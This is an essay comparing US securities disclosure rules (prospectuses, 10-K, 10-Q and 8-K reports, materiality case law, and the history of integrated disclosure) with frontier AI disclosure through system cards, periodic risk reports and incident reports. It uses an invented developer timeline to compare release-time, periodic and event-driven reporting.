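# Continuous reporting or release-time disclosure for frontier AI: lessons from securities law

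## Offering documents, periodic reports and their counterparts in AI

Disclosure rules oblige an organisation to publish facts that outsiders need and cannot easily find out for themselves. US securities law is a long-established system of such rules, governing what a company must tell the people who buy and hold its shares. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have recently begun to publish documents with a comparable purpose. Some describe what a new model can do and how it might cause harm, some review the risk from all of a company's models together, and some report things that went wrong.

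An organisation can report when it puts something on the market, on fixed dates, or in response to particular events. Listed companies in the US do all three. Frontier AI developers began with reports at launch and have since added the other two kinds, partly because state law now requires them. How much weight each kind should carry in AI is an open question. Some ninety years of securities practice are relevant, but only to the extent that selling shares resembles releasing a model.

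### What a listed company files

US securities law splits its disclosure duties between two statutes passed in the years after the 1929 crash. The preamble of the *Securities Act of 1933* gives the Act's purpose as "full and fair disclosure" about securities on sale, and its central duties apply at the offering. The core of the Act is Section 5. According to Open Casebook's *Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933* (2024), a text for law students, a company cannot offer securities until it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which administers both statutes, and cannot sell them until that statement is effective. Private offerings to a limited number of people are exempt, so a large company can raise money for years without publishing a registration statement.

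A company making its first public offering usually files its registration statement on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus given to investors. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, registration statements describe the company's properties, business and financial condition, and the accounts must follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the common US accounting rules. They also give the terms of the offer and explain how the company plans to use the money. All of this describes the company as it stood around one date.

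The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company to keep filing reports after the offering, for as long as it stays public. Under Rule 15d-13 (as reproduced on FindLaw), a newly registered company must file its first quarterly report for the first quarter that the financial statements in its registration statement did not cover, so there is no gap between the prospectus and the periodic reports.

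The annual report, on Form 10-K, is the fullest of that series. Most US public companies must file one. The SEC's investor guide, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, goes through its contents. The company describes its business, its most significant risks and its important lawsuits. Management then explains the year's results in its own words, including any known trend or uncertainty that could materially affect them. Audited financial statements follow, with items on internal controls, directors and executive pay. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report. The SEC must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years, though it does not vouch for their accuracy.

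As of July 2026, the largest companies had 60 days after the end of their financial year to file an annual report, a middle group had 75 and all others had 90, according to *Form 10-K, for annual and transition reports* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For a company whose year ends on 31 December, the deadline falls between 1 and 31 March, depending on its size.

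The same companies file Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters, but not the fourth, because the 10-K covers the full year. Under the eCFR's *Form 10-Q, for quarterly and transition reports*, larger companies have 40 days from the end of the quarter to file and smaller ones have 45. The 10-Q is an abbreviated 10-K, with financial statements, management's discussion, legal proceedings and risk factors for the quarter.

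Form 8-K, the current report, has no fixed schedule. A company files one when an event on the SEC's list occurs, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* gives the usual deadline as four business days after the event, and the form is meant to spare investors from waiting for the next 10-Q or 10-K. Companies may also use it to report anything else they think important.

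### When a fact is material

Materiality limits what a company must disclose in these forms. Its standard definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC and then proposed to acquire all of TSC's assets in exchange for National stock and warrants. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes, and recommended approval. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over omissions from the statement, including that National's president chaired TSC's board and its executive vice president chaired TSC's executive committee.

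An appeals court had found for Northway because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider such facts important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too weak and held that a fact is material only if it has a "substantial likelihood" of mattering to a reasonable shareholder's voting decision. A fact can meet this test without changing the shareholder's vote, as long as it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available.

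The mix of available information mattered in TSC itself. Shareholders had already been told that National owned 34 percent of the company, that five of the ten directors were its nominees, and what jobs those nominees held at National. The Court therefore declined to say that the two omitted chairmanships were so obviously important that a judge could rule on them without a trial. It also defended the higher threshold on the practical ground that managers who fear liability for every small omission will protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". That concern is relevant to AI system cards, some of which run to several hundred pages.

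*TSC* works well for settled facts, but many of the facts investors care about are possibilities, which the U.S. Supreme Court addressed in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Combustion Engineering began merger talks with Basic, a maker of materials for the steel industry, in September 1976. Basic publicly denied the talks three times in 1977 and 1978. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold between the first denial and the merger announcement sued.

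Basic argued that merger talks cannot be material until the parties agree on price and structure, because many talks fail and investors might read too much into them. The Court rejected this argument, quoting a lower court's remark that it "assumes that investors are nitwits". It held that materiality depends on a balance of the probability that the event will happen and its magnitude if it does. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between principals are evidence of probability. The size of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price are evidence of magnitude.

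The Court described balancing an event's probability against its magnitude, and multiplying the two illustrates the idea. Suppose a company's shares trade at $30, and there is a one-in-five chance that a rival will buy it for $45 a share. The expected gain is a fifth of $15, or $3, which is 10 percent of the share price. The same company also has a 90 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it 20 cents a share, so the expected loss is 18 cents, or 0.6 percent. The merger is very likely material even though it probably won't happen, while the near-certain loss in court probably isn't.

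There is no official cut-off between those two figures. In *Basic* the Court quoted with approval an advisory committee that had told the SEC not to look for a numerical formula. The Court took the same approach in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), where a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm to patients were material only if they were statistically significant. The Court rejected that argument and, according to the law firm Proskauer, relied heavily on *TSC* and *Basic* in doing so. A company therefore has to judge what is material, and may have to do so on thin evidence.

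The definition of materiality also does little to determine when a company must disclose. In *Basic*, the Court said the case was about whether the company's statements were accurate and complete, and that any argument that disclosure would have been premature belonged to the separate question of when a duty to disclose arises. A company can lawfully withhold material information until an offering, the end of a quarter or a listed event triggers that duty, and choosing among these triggers is a policy decision.

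### The AI documents

Frontier developers now produce documents for each of those triggers. A system card comes out with a new model and describes its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and the tests the developer ran. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires a transparency report at release, and a system card can satisfy this requirement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models. Incident reports follow an event. SB 53 requires developers to report a defined list of "critical safety incidents" to the state.

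The safety framework is harder to match to a securities filing, because securities law has no separate form for it. It is a standing document that explains how a developer assesses and manages severe risks across its models, and the developer can revise it. The closest equivalent is probably the code of ethics, which is also a standing company policy. A listed company must generally report amendments to its code on an 8-K or on its website.

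| Trigger | Securities document | AI document | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering or release | Form S-1, including the prospectus | System card; transparency report under SB 53 | An S-1 covers the whole company, a system card one model. The SEC's process can hold up a sale; SB 53 has no such step. |
| Fixed date | Form 10-K each year; Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters | Periodic risk report, such as Anthropic's Risk Report | A 10-K contains audited accounts under common rules. Developers have no agreed accounting for risk. |
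| Listed event | Form 8-K, usually within four business days | Incident report, such as a report of a critical safety incident | An 8-K is public at once. California's incident reports go to the state. |
| Revision of a standing policy | No form of its own; closest to an amended code of ethics | Safety framework | A code of ethics governs the conduct of people. A safety framework also governs tests and thresholds for models. |

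The lack of agreed accounting for AI risk is a serious weakness in the middle of this table. Two 10-Ks are comparable because GAAP fixes what counts as revenue or debt. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford on four common proposals for AI regulation, identifies the lack of technical consensus on standards and metrics as a problem for all four, including disclosure. Even when a quarterly risk report arrives on time, its readers may be unable to tell whether the risk has risen since the last report or whether one developer's risk is higher than another's.

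### An invented model, from March to July

To compare the three triggers on the same facts, suppose a developer publishes a system card with each release, a risk report on the 10-Q calendar (45 days after each quarter), and a notice within four business days of any event on a set list. No real developer has exactly these duties, but using the securities deadlines makes the delays easy to compare.

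On 10 March the developer releases a model with a system card, which describes the tests and concludes that the model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without expert help. Everything in the card is correct that day. If the developer published only periodic reports, readers would not get this information until 15 May.

On 12 May the developer loosens a filter on requests about computer security because it was also turning away legitimate users. The model keeps its name and its card. Unless the developer chooses to amend that card, no release-time document will record the change, because the next card will cover the next model. The risk report due on 15 May covers the months to the end of March, so the developer can wait to report the change until 14 August, 94 days after it took effect. An event notice would disclose it much sooner, if changes to safeguards were on the list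 of events that require notice. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) propose that the SEC add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K, and their examples of what should count include "impactful changes to safety guardrails".

A developer that offers a model as a service keeps running it and can change it at any time. Share offerings have no good parallel to this, because a company cannot quietly alter shares it has already sold.

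On Tuesday 9 June the developer's staff connect the model to a new set of software tools and find that it can break into well-defended networks by itself. The March system card is now wrong on the point that matters most. The periodic report would correct it on 14 August, 66 days later, while an event notice would be due by Monday 15 June. But it is unclear whether the discovery counts as an event, since nobody has attacked anything, and a list made up of harms and escapes would not cover it. Under securities law, a company that concludes that investors should no longer rely on its earlier financial statements because of an error must report this on an 8-K, whether or not anyone has lost money. An AI rule could treat a system card the same way.

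On 6 July the developer starts using a stronger model inside the company to write code and run experiments. It has no plan to release the model, so there will be no system card. On a strict reading, the model belongs in the third-quarter report, which is due in mid-November, more than four months later. The developer could disclose it sooner, in the 14 August report, if it had to discuss known trends and uncertainties there, as the managers of listed companies do in a 10-Q. It would again have to file an event notice only if the start of internal use is on the list of events that require one.

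The system card alone would disclose only the facts from March. The periodic report would cover everything later, but slowly, while the event notice would be fast but limited to the kinds of events listed in advance. The example is a little unfair to system cards because all the problems arise after a release and no other release follows. If a developer releases a new model every few weeks, its system cards start to work like periodic reports, at least for models the public can use, though they would still not cover the model of 6 July.

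Guha and colleagues offer some support for using event-driven rules to address the gap in June. They are cautious about regulating AI heavily, but they encourage policymakers to reduce the information gap about emerging risks, for example through adverse-event reporting. The hypothetical discovery suggests that such a rule would have to cover findings as well as accidents.

### People who never bought anything

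Investors choose to bear the risk that a share will lose value. They can ask for a lower price or keep their money. They do not have to read the prospectus, and most don't. In *Basic* the U.S. Supreme Court allowed shareholders to sue without proof that they had relied on the company's false denials, on the theory that the share price in a well-developed market reflects public information. Analysts read the filings and trade on them, which moves the price, so a buyer who has read nothing still pays a price that reflects the filings.

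If an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital's computer systems, better disclosure cannot help the patients in the way it helps shareholders. The patients bought nothing, so they had no price to refuse, and no market conveys the information to them. Someone who is able to act, such as a regulator, an insurer or the hospital's own security staff, has to read the disclosures on their behalf. Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure to government is effective only if the agency has the technical expertise to identify the relevant information and verify it.

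What counts as material depends on who the disclosure is for. Strauss and O'Reilly want to keep the focus on investors, and define material information by AI's effect on a firm's operations, customers and earnings. They have good reasons, since courts and boards have decades of practice with the concept and companies already have the forms. Many harms to outsiders would also be material to investors, because they would lead to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Strauss and O'Reilly would leave the risk of a runaway superintelligence out of corporate filings entirely, because they think the risks that need disclosure come from competition for markets.

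The difficulty is in the magnitude half of the *Basic* test. A shareholder can lose no more than the shares are worth. If an accident with a model would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $100 billion, an investor would count the first figure but only the part of the second that the company would have to pay. This may not matter much for ordinary product failures, but it matters a great deal for the severe risks that safety frameworks address, where a developer could apply the investor's test honestly and still leave out the fact that the public most needed.

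Securities filings and system cards also differ in scope. Because a share is a claim on a whole company, even an S-1 for a small issue of shares has to describe the entire business, and the 10-K keeps that scope every year afterwards. A system card describes one model, and it can do so very well, in the detail a hospital or a bank wants when deciding whether to use that model. It is less useful on anything that depends on several models at once or on the company around them, such as whether one model is checking the work of another or how many people can switch off a safeguard. Even ten excellent cards would not describe the developer as a whole, and in the invented case they would have omitted its most capable system.

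## How US securities law shifted its weight from the offering to the company

Congress passed the two securities statutes a year apart, and for decades they ran as separate systems. A company that filed annual reports under the 1934 Act still had to write a full prospectus under the 1933 Act each time it sold new shares, even if the market already knew most of the contents. Underwriters, companies and their advisers laboured over a long prospectus for every sale, and SEC staff reviewed each one closely (Greene, *The Securities Act and the Exchange Act*), although much of that effort went into repeating earlier reports.

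The emphasis on the offering had suited the market of the 1930s. According to the SEC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee* (1996), about 400 registration statements took effect in an average year in the 1930s and 1940s, compared with more than 8,000 by the mid-1990s. The commissioners themselves met to review the few that came in each week. Trading between investors was worth only a few times as much as new issues. The general public had few ways to invest other than buying shares in an offering, so it made sense to put the information there.

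### The companies outside the system

The 1934 Act required periodic reports from companies listed on a stock exchange. A company could usually avoid reporting if its shares traded only "over the counter", meaning through dealers rather than on an exchange. This gap grew with the over-the-counter market, where sales rose from 16 percent of the value of exchange sales in 1935 to 61 percent in 1961, according to Varma's *Questioning the benefits of 1930s US securities reforms*.

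Congress closed most of the gap with the Securities Acts Amendments of 1964, which extended the duties of listed companies to large companies traded over the counter. A company now had to report if it was large enough and had enough shareholders, whether or not it had ever listed its shares or made a registered offering.

### Cohen's argument

Milton Cohen, a securities lawyer, directed the SEC's Special Study of the Securities Markets, a large investigation published in 1963. His 1966 *Harvard Law Review* article, "Truth in Securities" Revisited, built on the study's recommendations for integrating the two Acts, according to *Reform of Securities Laws*, a law article of the period.

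Cohen argued that because Congress passed the offering statute first, the prospectus became the main disclosure document and the periodic reports became an addition to it. If Congress had passed the Acts in the opposite order, or as a single law, he argued, the combined requirements "would have been quite different". Congress would have started with continuous disclosure by companies whose shares trade actively, and only then asked what more an offering required.

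Most trading happens after the offering. Someone who buys 100 shares from another investor in March needs to know about the company's debts just as much as someone who buys 100 new shares from the company in April, because the shares are identical. According to the SEC committee, investors traded about $5.5 trillion of shares with each other in 1995, while companies sold about $155 billion of new ones, a ratio of roughly 35 to 1. A rule that produces good information only at an offering therefore does little for most buyers.

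Cohen concluded that disclosure should be organized around the company, and that offering documents should build on that disclosure. He proposed two rules for the prospectus of a company that already reports continuously. First, the prospectus should only have to contain information that matters more to buyers in the offering than to other investors. Second, the law should require a prospectus only if it will reach buyers in time to affect their decisions or does something that a public filing cannot. The committee quoted both rules in an appendix, the SEC's *Essential Elements of the Company Registration System*.

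The second rule addressed late delivery of the prospectus. Sellers could wait to deliver it until they sent the written confirmation of the sale, so buyers often received it days after deciding to buy.

Cohen wanted the law to treat continuous registrants differently from other companies, and his argument did not justify letting newcomers skip the prospectus. It also depended on periodic reports being good enough to replace the company information in a prospectus. In 1985 he was still not satisfied that they were. He wrote that companies tended to take periodic disclosures less seriously than offering disclosures, and that the periodic disclosures were of lower quality.

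### Pointing to reports already on file

The SEC moved towards Cohen's position over the next sixteen years. The Wheat Report, an internal policy study of 1969, recognised that unsophisticated investors might need professional help to use a prospectus, and that repeating company information was unnecessary, at least where analysts followed the company widely. A second advisory committee reported in 1977. *The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Disclosure Study* (Sommer, 1978) traces the committee's origins partly to research on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that share prices quickly absorb public information. If the hypothesis is right, the price of a well-followed company's new shares already reflects the facts in its annual report, and buyers gain little from reading them again in a prospectus.

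In 1982 the SEC adopted an integrated disclosure system for the two Acts. It relies on incorporation by reference, which means that if a company names a filed report in an offering document, the law treats the report's contents as part of that document.

Suppose a listed company files its 10-K on 25 February, a 10-Q on 5 May and an 8-K about a new chief executive on 2 June. On 15 July it sells $200 million of new shares. If it qualifies for Form S-3, the short registration form, its prospectus can give the price and number of shares, the use of the money and the risks of this sale, and list the three reports, where readers can find the accounts and a description of the business. The company must also disclose any material development since its last filing. A first-time issuer making the same kind of sale would have to put all of this into its S-1.

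At the same time, the SEC adopted shelf registration, which lets a company register securities in advance and sell them in batches when it wants to raise money. Reports that the company files later automatically become part of the registration, which keeps it current without a rewrite. From 1992, a company could put several types of security on one shelf without saying how much of each it would sell.

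Incorporation by reference also makes errors in a periodic report more serious. If the February 10-K overstates sales, so does the July prospectus that incorporates it, and the company faces the stricter liability that applies to offerings. Periodic reports therefore have to be accurate enough to use in selling shares, even in years when the company doesn't sell any.

### The proposal to register companies instead of offerings

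The 1995 committee, chaired by SEC Commissioner Steven Wallman, wanted to finish what the 1982 reforms had begun. It unanimously proposed "company registration", under which the SEC would register a company once instead of registering each of its offerings. In the covering letter published with its report (SEC 1996), the committee wrote that a system relying on high-quality disclosure only when a company offers securities "disserves the investing public".

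An eligible company would file a new Form C-1 with a general description of its financing plans and the securities it might sell. All its existing and future reports would become part of that registration. In most cases, it could then sell shares without further registration or staff review, paying the SEC's fee as it sold them.

The information on file at the time of an offering would be essentially the same as before, but companies would have more freedom to choose what they delivered to buyers. A company selling more than about 3 percent of its publicly held shares would file the terms on an 8-K no later than the first sale. Companies would have to disclose any material news not yet on file, either earlier on the day of the sale or up to three business days before it, so that the market could absorb the news. Sellers would have to deliver a formal prospectus only in unusual cases, such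 as an offering of voting shares equal to 20 percent or more of those already publicly held. The committee estimated that about 70 percent of common-share offerings in which underwriters bought the whole issue would fall below that level.

In one respect this would have been faster than the shelf rules, which let a company wait two business days before filing the supplement that described a particular sale. During those two days, people trading the same shares in the market lacked information that buyers in the offering had already received. The committee wanted both groups to get it at the same time.

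It recommended starting with a voluntary pilot for larger, established companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Task Force Recommends Rule Changes to Simplify Offerings*, the pilot would have been open to 30 percent of public companies for two years. A group within the New York State Bar Association supported the idea in concept, and the SEC sought public comment on it. But the SEC kept requiring companies to register offerings. In 2005 it gave the largest companies, which it called well-known seasoned issuers, several of the same benefits, including shelf registrations that take effect automatically and fees they can pay at the time of sale.

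### Why the prospectus survived

A company making its first public offering has no past reports to incorporate by reference and no market price that reflects what analysts know, so its prospectus has to supply all the information at once. Even the 1996 committee, which wanted to end the registration of offerings by reporting companies, kept it for first offerings.

A company also has an unusually strong motive to exaggerate when it sells shares, because it receives the buyers' money, whereas a flattering quarterly report may raise its share price but doesn't bring in money. The company also chooses when to sell, so it can sell after a good quarter and before a bad one. Both points apply to established companies as well as new ones, which helps explain why even company registration required companies to file material news before a sale.

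Finally, outsiders check a prospectus more thoroughly than most periodic reports. Underwriters, the investment banks that sell new shares to the public, can be liable for false statements in the registration statement unless they show that they investigated the company with reasonable care. In a first offering, the banks may have months for this investigation, called due diligence, but a company selling from a shelf may want to complete the sale within a day.

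The SEC committee thought shelf registration and reliance on periodic reports might already be making it harder for underwriters, directors and auditors to do this work. It wanted to spread the checking across the year instead, with outside auditors reviewing interim accounts and a board committee overseeing disclosure continuously. Legal scholars who studied the shelf system largely accepted that faster offerings meant less due diligence by underwriters, but disagreed about how much that diligence had been worth. If it was worth little, the case for long offering documents from established companies is weak, though this doesn't affect the case for requiring them from newcomers, which haven't yet filed any periodic reports.

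### The May 2026 proposal

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed opening Form S-3, the short registration form, to almost every reporting company. Currently, a company must have reported for 12 months to use the form. To sell unlimited amounts of its own securities, it must also have $75 million of shares in public hands or, as Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Significant Reforms to Registered Offering Framework* notes, meet one of several alternative tests. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the proposal would drop the 12-month and $75 million requirements for companies that are up to date with their reports. Foreign companies that qualify for the SEC's separate reporting regime would not get the wider access for now.

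Under the proposed rules, a company could file a shelf registration right after its initial public offering, although agreements with its underwriters might stop it from selling for a while (Cleary, 2026). Most companies would then need to write a full S-1 only once. The SEC estimates that over 60 percent more companies could use shelf registration, and that the number with benefits like those of today's well-known seasoned issuers would rise by more than 200 percent (A&O Shearman, *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026). As of 23 November 2026 this was still a proposal, and A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027.

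The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Letter to SEC on Registered Offering Reform* supports wider access because it would spare more companies the cost and delay of repeating the S-1 process. However, a company in its first months on the market would have very few reports to rely on. The SEC has also proposed to loosen the reporting requirements. Under a companion proposal, about 81 percent of reporting companies would not need an outside auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. A separate proposal would let companies report every six months instead of every quarter.

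The 1996 committee warned against this combination, writing in its letter that "any streamlining without improving the current disclosure process should not be acceptable". The 2026 proposals may still be worthwhile for small companies with high compliance costs, but they omit the committee's condition for relying on periodic reports.

### Did mandatory disclosure help investors?

The shift towards continuous reports rests on the assumption that investors benefit from them. Economists began testing the benefits of mandatory disclosure in the 1960s, and the early results were discouraging for the SEC.

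Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, criticized Cohen's Special Study for supporting stricter rules for brokers mainly with four hand-picked cases. He offered a test of the SEC's earlier work as an example of what the study should have done. Jackson (2024), in *Reconsidering George Stigler v. Milton Cohen*, regards Stigler's article as a turning point in academic opinion of the SEC.

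Stigler studied new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28, before the SEC existed, and from 1949–55. He included issues above $2.5 million in the first period and above $5 million in the second, and followed their prices relative to the market for five years. For example, if a share issued at $20 trades at $18 a year later, it is at 90 percent of its starting price. If the market has risen to 120 percent of its starting level, the share's score is 90 divided by 120, or 75 percent. These were his results for common stock, with the standard deviation showing how widely individual issues varied.

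| Years after issue | 1923–28: average score | 1949–55: average score | 1923–28: standard deviation | 1949–55: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

After one year the two averages were almost identical, and Stigler considered this the most relevant comparison for speculative new issues. The later group did significantly better in the third and fourth years, but he attributed most of that difference to the earlier group's many 1928 issues, which soon ran into the Depression. He concluded that registration had no important effect on the quality of new securities.

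The data are too noisy to support such a firm conclusion. Stigler's one-year comparison had 84 issues in the first group and 47 in the second, and the scores varied widely. A rough calculation from his figures gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so registration could have improved first-year results by 5 or even 10 points without the test detecting it. The 1920s also already had some disclosure rules, set by states and stock exchanges.

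Comparing returns could also miss a benefit of disclosure. If buyers in the 1920s knew that companies were hiding things, they would have paid less for new shares. Their returns could then match those of buyers in the 1950s, even if disclosure had made honest companies much better off by letting them sell shares at a fair price.

The fall in the standard deviations means that new issues in the 1950s produced fewer extreme results, good or bad. A defender of the SEC could credit the agency with keeping out frauds, but Stigler thought it had mostly kept out young companies. Of the 53 common-stock issues in 1923–27, 38 came from companies less than three years old, compared with 6 of 26 in 1949–54. His data can't separate the two explanations. If he was right, requiring a burdensome document before companies can sell stock to the public does harm that no study of surviving companies' returns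 will detect.

In a March 1973 article in the *American Economic Review*, George Benston examined the periodic reports required by the 1934 Act. He compared large companies that had already published their sales figures before the Act with those that had not. The Act forced a bigger change on the second group, so if the disclosures were valuable, that group's share prices should have behaved differently. Benston found no measurable effect. In a speech that September, Sommer (1973), then an SEC commissioner, described the article as attacking the value of disclosure more than the principle.

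Benston's design suited the question of continuous reporting better than Stigler's, but it tested a narrow change. The two groups differed in whether they had published one item, sales, and both came under the rest of the Act at the same time. Comparing them could not reveal any benefit they shared, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole.

The 1964 amendments provided a sharper test because they extended an existing system to new companies. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared over-the-counter companies that had to start reporting with similar exchange-listed companies that had been reporting for years. In the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply, the most affected companies earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what general market movements would predict)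 of about 3.5 percent. From the law's first proposal until it took effect, the estimated gain was between 11.5 and 22.1 percent.

The estimate for the longer period is larger but less reliable, because other things could have raised the prices of over-the-counter companies over so many months. The 3.5 percent figure covers a short period, so other causes are less likely to explain it. In a condensed version of the paper for the magazine *Regulation*, Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the benefits, as measured by stock returns, substantially outweighed the cost of compliance.

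The 1964 law also extended rules on proxy statements and insider trading to the same companies, so these returns still don't show which of its requirements investors valued. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of insiders, who could no longer profit as easily from what they alone knew. That would benefit outside shareholders without making the company more productive.

More recent work has reopened the question for the 1934 Act as well. Benston had looked for effects on returns over longer periods, but Binz and Graham's *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* examined share prices in short periods around earnings announcements. It found that the announcements became more informative after the Act, and that the increase was larger for companies in the treatment group than in the comparison group. This shows that the reports gave investors new information, but not that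 the information was worth its cost.

Overall, the evidence favours mandatory periodic reports, most clearly for companies that had previously disclosed little. Benston may have found no effect partly because his companies were already well known. None of the studies compares a periodic report with a prospectus, so they cannot show which deserves more weight. They also measure gains to shareholders, which are a poor guide to the value of disclosure for people who own no shares.

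### What a newer system could take from this

AI disclosure also began with launch documents and added periodic reports later, so Cohen's question about the order applies to it too. A developer with a current report on the whole company, such as Anthropic's Risk Report, could cite it in each system card instead of repeating company-wide information. The cards would be shorter, and people affected by the developer's other models would not have to search each new card for relevant facts.

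But a system card cannot be shortened as much as an S-3 prospectus. A new share in a listed company is usually identical to the shares already trading, so the buyer needs to learn little beyond the terms of the sale. A new model differs from the previous one, and no earlier report will contain its safety test results. The 1996 committee would still have required a company issuing a new type of security to give buyers its terms and specific risks. Most model releases are closer to that case than to a routine sale of shares.

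The 1964 extension is more relevant to a developer that keeps its best model for internal use. Congress required reports from companies that had neither listed their shares nor made a registered offering. An AI rule could likewise apply to a developer because of its size or the capability of its models, even if it has not released them.

A new AI developer would still have to publish a full account of the company and the model at its first release. Continuous reporting made offering documents shorter for established companies, but no reform from 1982 to the 2026 proposal has removed the long document for a first public offering. Companies could use the short form only once they had a record of reports for investors to consult. If AI developers could shorten their system cards before their periodic reports were reliable, readers might not be able to find the omitted information elsewhere.

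## Form 8-K: deciding which events must be reported within four business days

For most of its history, Form 8-K covered few events and allowed long delays. The SEC created the form in 1936 and let companies file it up to ten days after the end of the month in which the event occurred, according to Cohen, Jackson and Mitts in *The 8-K Trading Gap* (2015). A company could wait until 10 April to report an event from 1 March. The SEC shortened the deadline in 1977, and by 2002 companies had either five business days or 15 calendar days, depending on the event. They had to report only nine kinds of event, according to the SEC's *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004), and could hold back much other significant news until the next periodic report.

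In June 2002 the SEC proposed a list of 22 events and a deadline of two business days, with an automatic two-day extension for companies that asked. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 409 of the Act requires public companies to disclose material changes in their finances or operations "on a rapid and current basis". The SEC decides by rule which information this covers, so the section did not by itself oblige companies to publish all material news quickly.

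The SEC received about 85 comment letters on its proposal, and some commenters asked for as long as ten business days to report. The final rule took effect on 23 August 2004. It added eight items to the form, moved two others from the periodic reports, and set a deadline of four business days for most items, with no extension. If an event happens on a Wednesday, the report is usually due the following Tuesday. FindLaw's *SEC Accelerates and Expands Reporting of Significant Events on Form 8-K*, a commentary from the time, described the rule as a possible start of a move from "periodic" to "continuous" reporting. The move was only partial, because companies still had to report news quickly only if it matched an item on the form.

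### Choosing the moment that starts the clock

A reporting deadline needs a start date, and much of the 2004 rule is about defining one. For example, companies objected that closing a division happens gradually, so nobody could say which day counted. The SEC decided that the deadline for reporting a restructuring would run from the day the board or an authorised officer commits the company to the plan. Deadlines for other items run from similar acts and decisions.

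| Form 8-K item | What starts the four business days | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01, new agreement | The company enters a material, enforceable contract outside its ordinary business | The contract itself, until the next periodic report |
| 2.05, restructuring | The board or an authorised officer commits the company to the plan | Cost estimates, until four business days after the company makes them |
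| 2.06, impairment (a loss in an asset's value) | The board or an authorised officer concludes that the accounts need a material charge | The whole notice, if the company reaches this conclusion while preparing periodic accounts and reports it there |
| 3.01, delisting notice | The exchange tells the company that it fails a listing rule | Any response that the company has not yet decided on |
| 5.02, new chief executive | The company makes the appointment | The whole notice, until the company's own public announcement |

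The SEC dropped some proposed items because it could not find a suitable moment to require a report. One item covered the loss of a major customer, but a customer can cut its orders gradually. Another covered letters of intent and other non-binding agreements. Several companies replied that they sign many such letters but complete few of the deals, so the reports would have encouraged speculation about transactions that never happened.

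Who controls whether an event must be reported matters as much as when the deadline starts. Before 2004, a company had to report a director's resignation over a disagreement only if the director wrote a letter describing the dispute and asked the company to disclose it. The rule now requires a report if an executive officer knows about the disagreement, whether or not the director wants publicity.

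The short deadline also limited what the SEC could ask companies to report. The SEC dropped a requirement for management to analyse the effects of a terminated contract or a restructuring, partly because such analysis may be hard to finish in a few days and is more useful alongside full accounts. The 8-K therefore gives the basic facts of an event, and investors often have to wait for the 10-Q to learn its effects.

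For seven 8-K items that call for quick judgement, including new agreements and restructurings, failing to file does not by itself expose a company to liability under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule. This protection lasts only until the company's periodic report for the relevant period is due, and that report must include the missing information. The company also keeps its right to use Form S-3, but it must file the overdue information before using the form to register an offering.

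Anyone writing a list of reportable AI events would also have to choose events with clear dates. A gradual increase in a model's danger has no clear date, but the start of internal use does, as does a developer's conclusion that its system card is wrong. The start of internal use is probably the better trigger, because it doesn't depend on the developer reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

### Trading before the filing

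Four business days also give insiders time to trade on news that the public doesn't have. Alma Cohen and colleagues call this period the 8-K trading gap. They started with about 702,000 8-Ks filed between 2004 and 2014 and removed several kinds, such as earnings announcements, which companies schedule in advance. This left 164,314 filings by 5,231 companies. In 15,419 cases, a director or officer had traded between the event and its disclosure.

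On average, these trades beat the market by 0.42 percent from the day of the trade to the day after the filing. Insiders seldom buy shares on the open market because their jobs and pay already depend on the company, but when they did, their purchases beat the market by 1.63 percent in about a week. Trades made in gaps of more than two days gained about 0.54 percent, compared with 0.20 percent in shorter gaps.

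Insiders know a great deal about their companies, so their trades might do well even without advance knowledge of a particular event. To allow for this, Cohen and colleagues looked at 4,692 filings that announced new agreements with customers or suppliers, whether or not any insider had traded. Someone who bought shares on the day of each agreement and sold them just before its disclosure would have beaten the market by 0.35 percent on average. This is good evidence that advance knowledge of the agreements was valuable in itself. Insiders were also over 20 percent more likely to buy on the open market between an agreement and its disclosure than at other times.

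The study does not establish that anyone broke the law or that the gap caused the profits. Some of the news may have reached the market before the 8-K did, though that should have reduced the returns. On average, insiders lost money when they traded before filings about legal matters.

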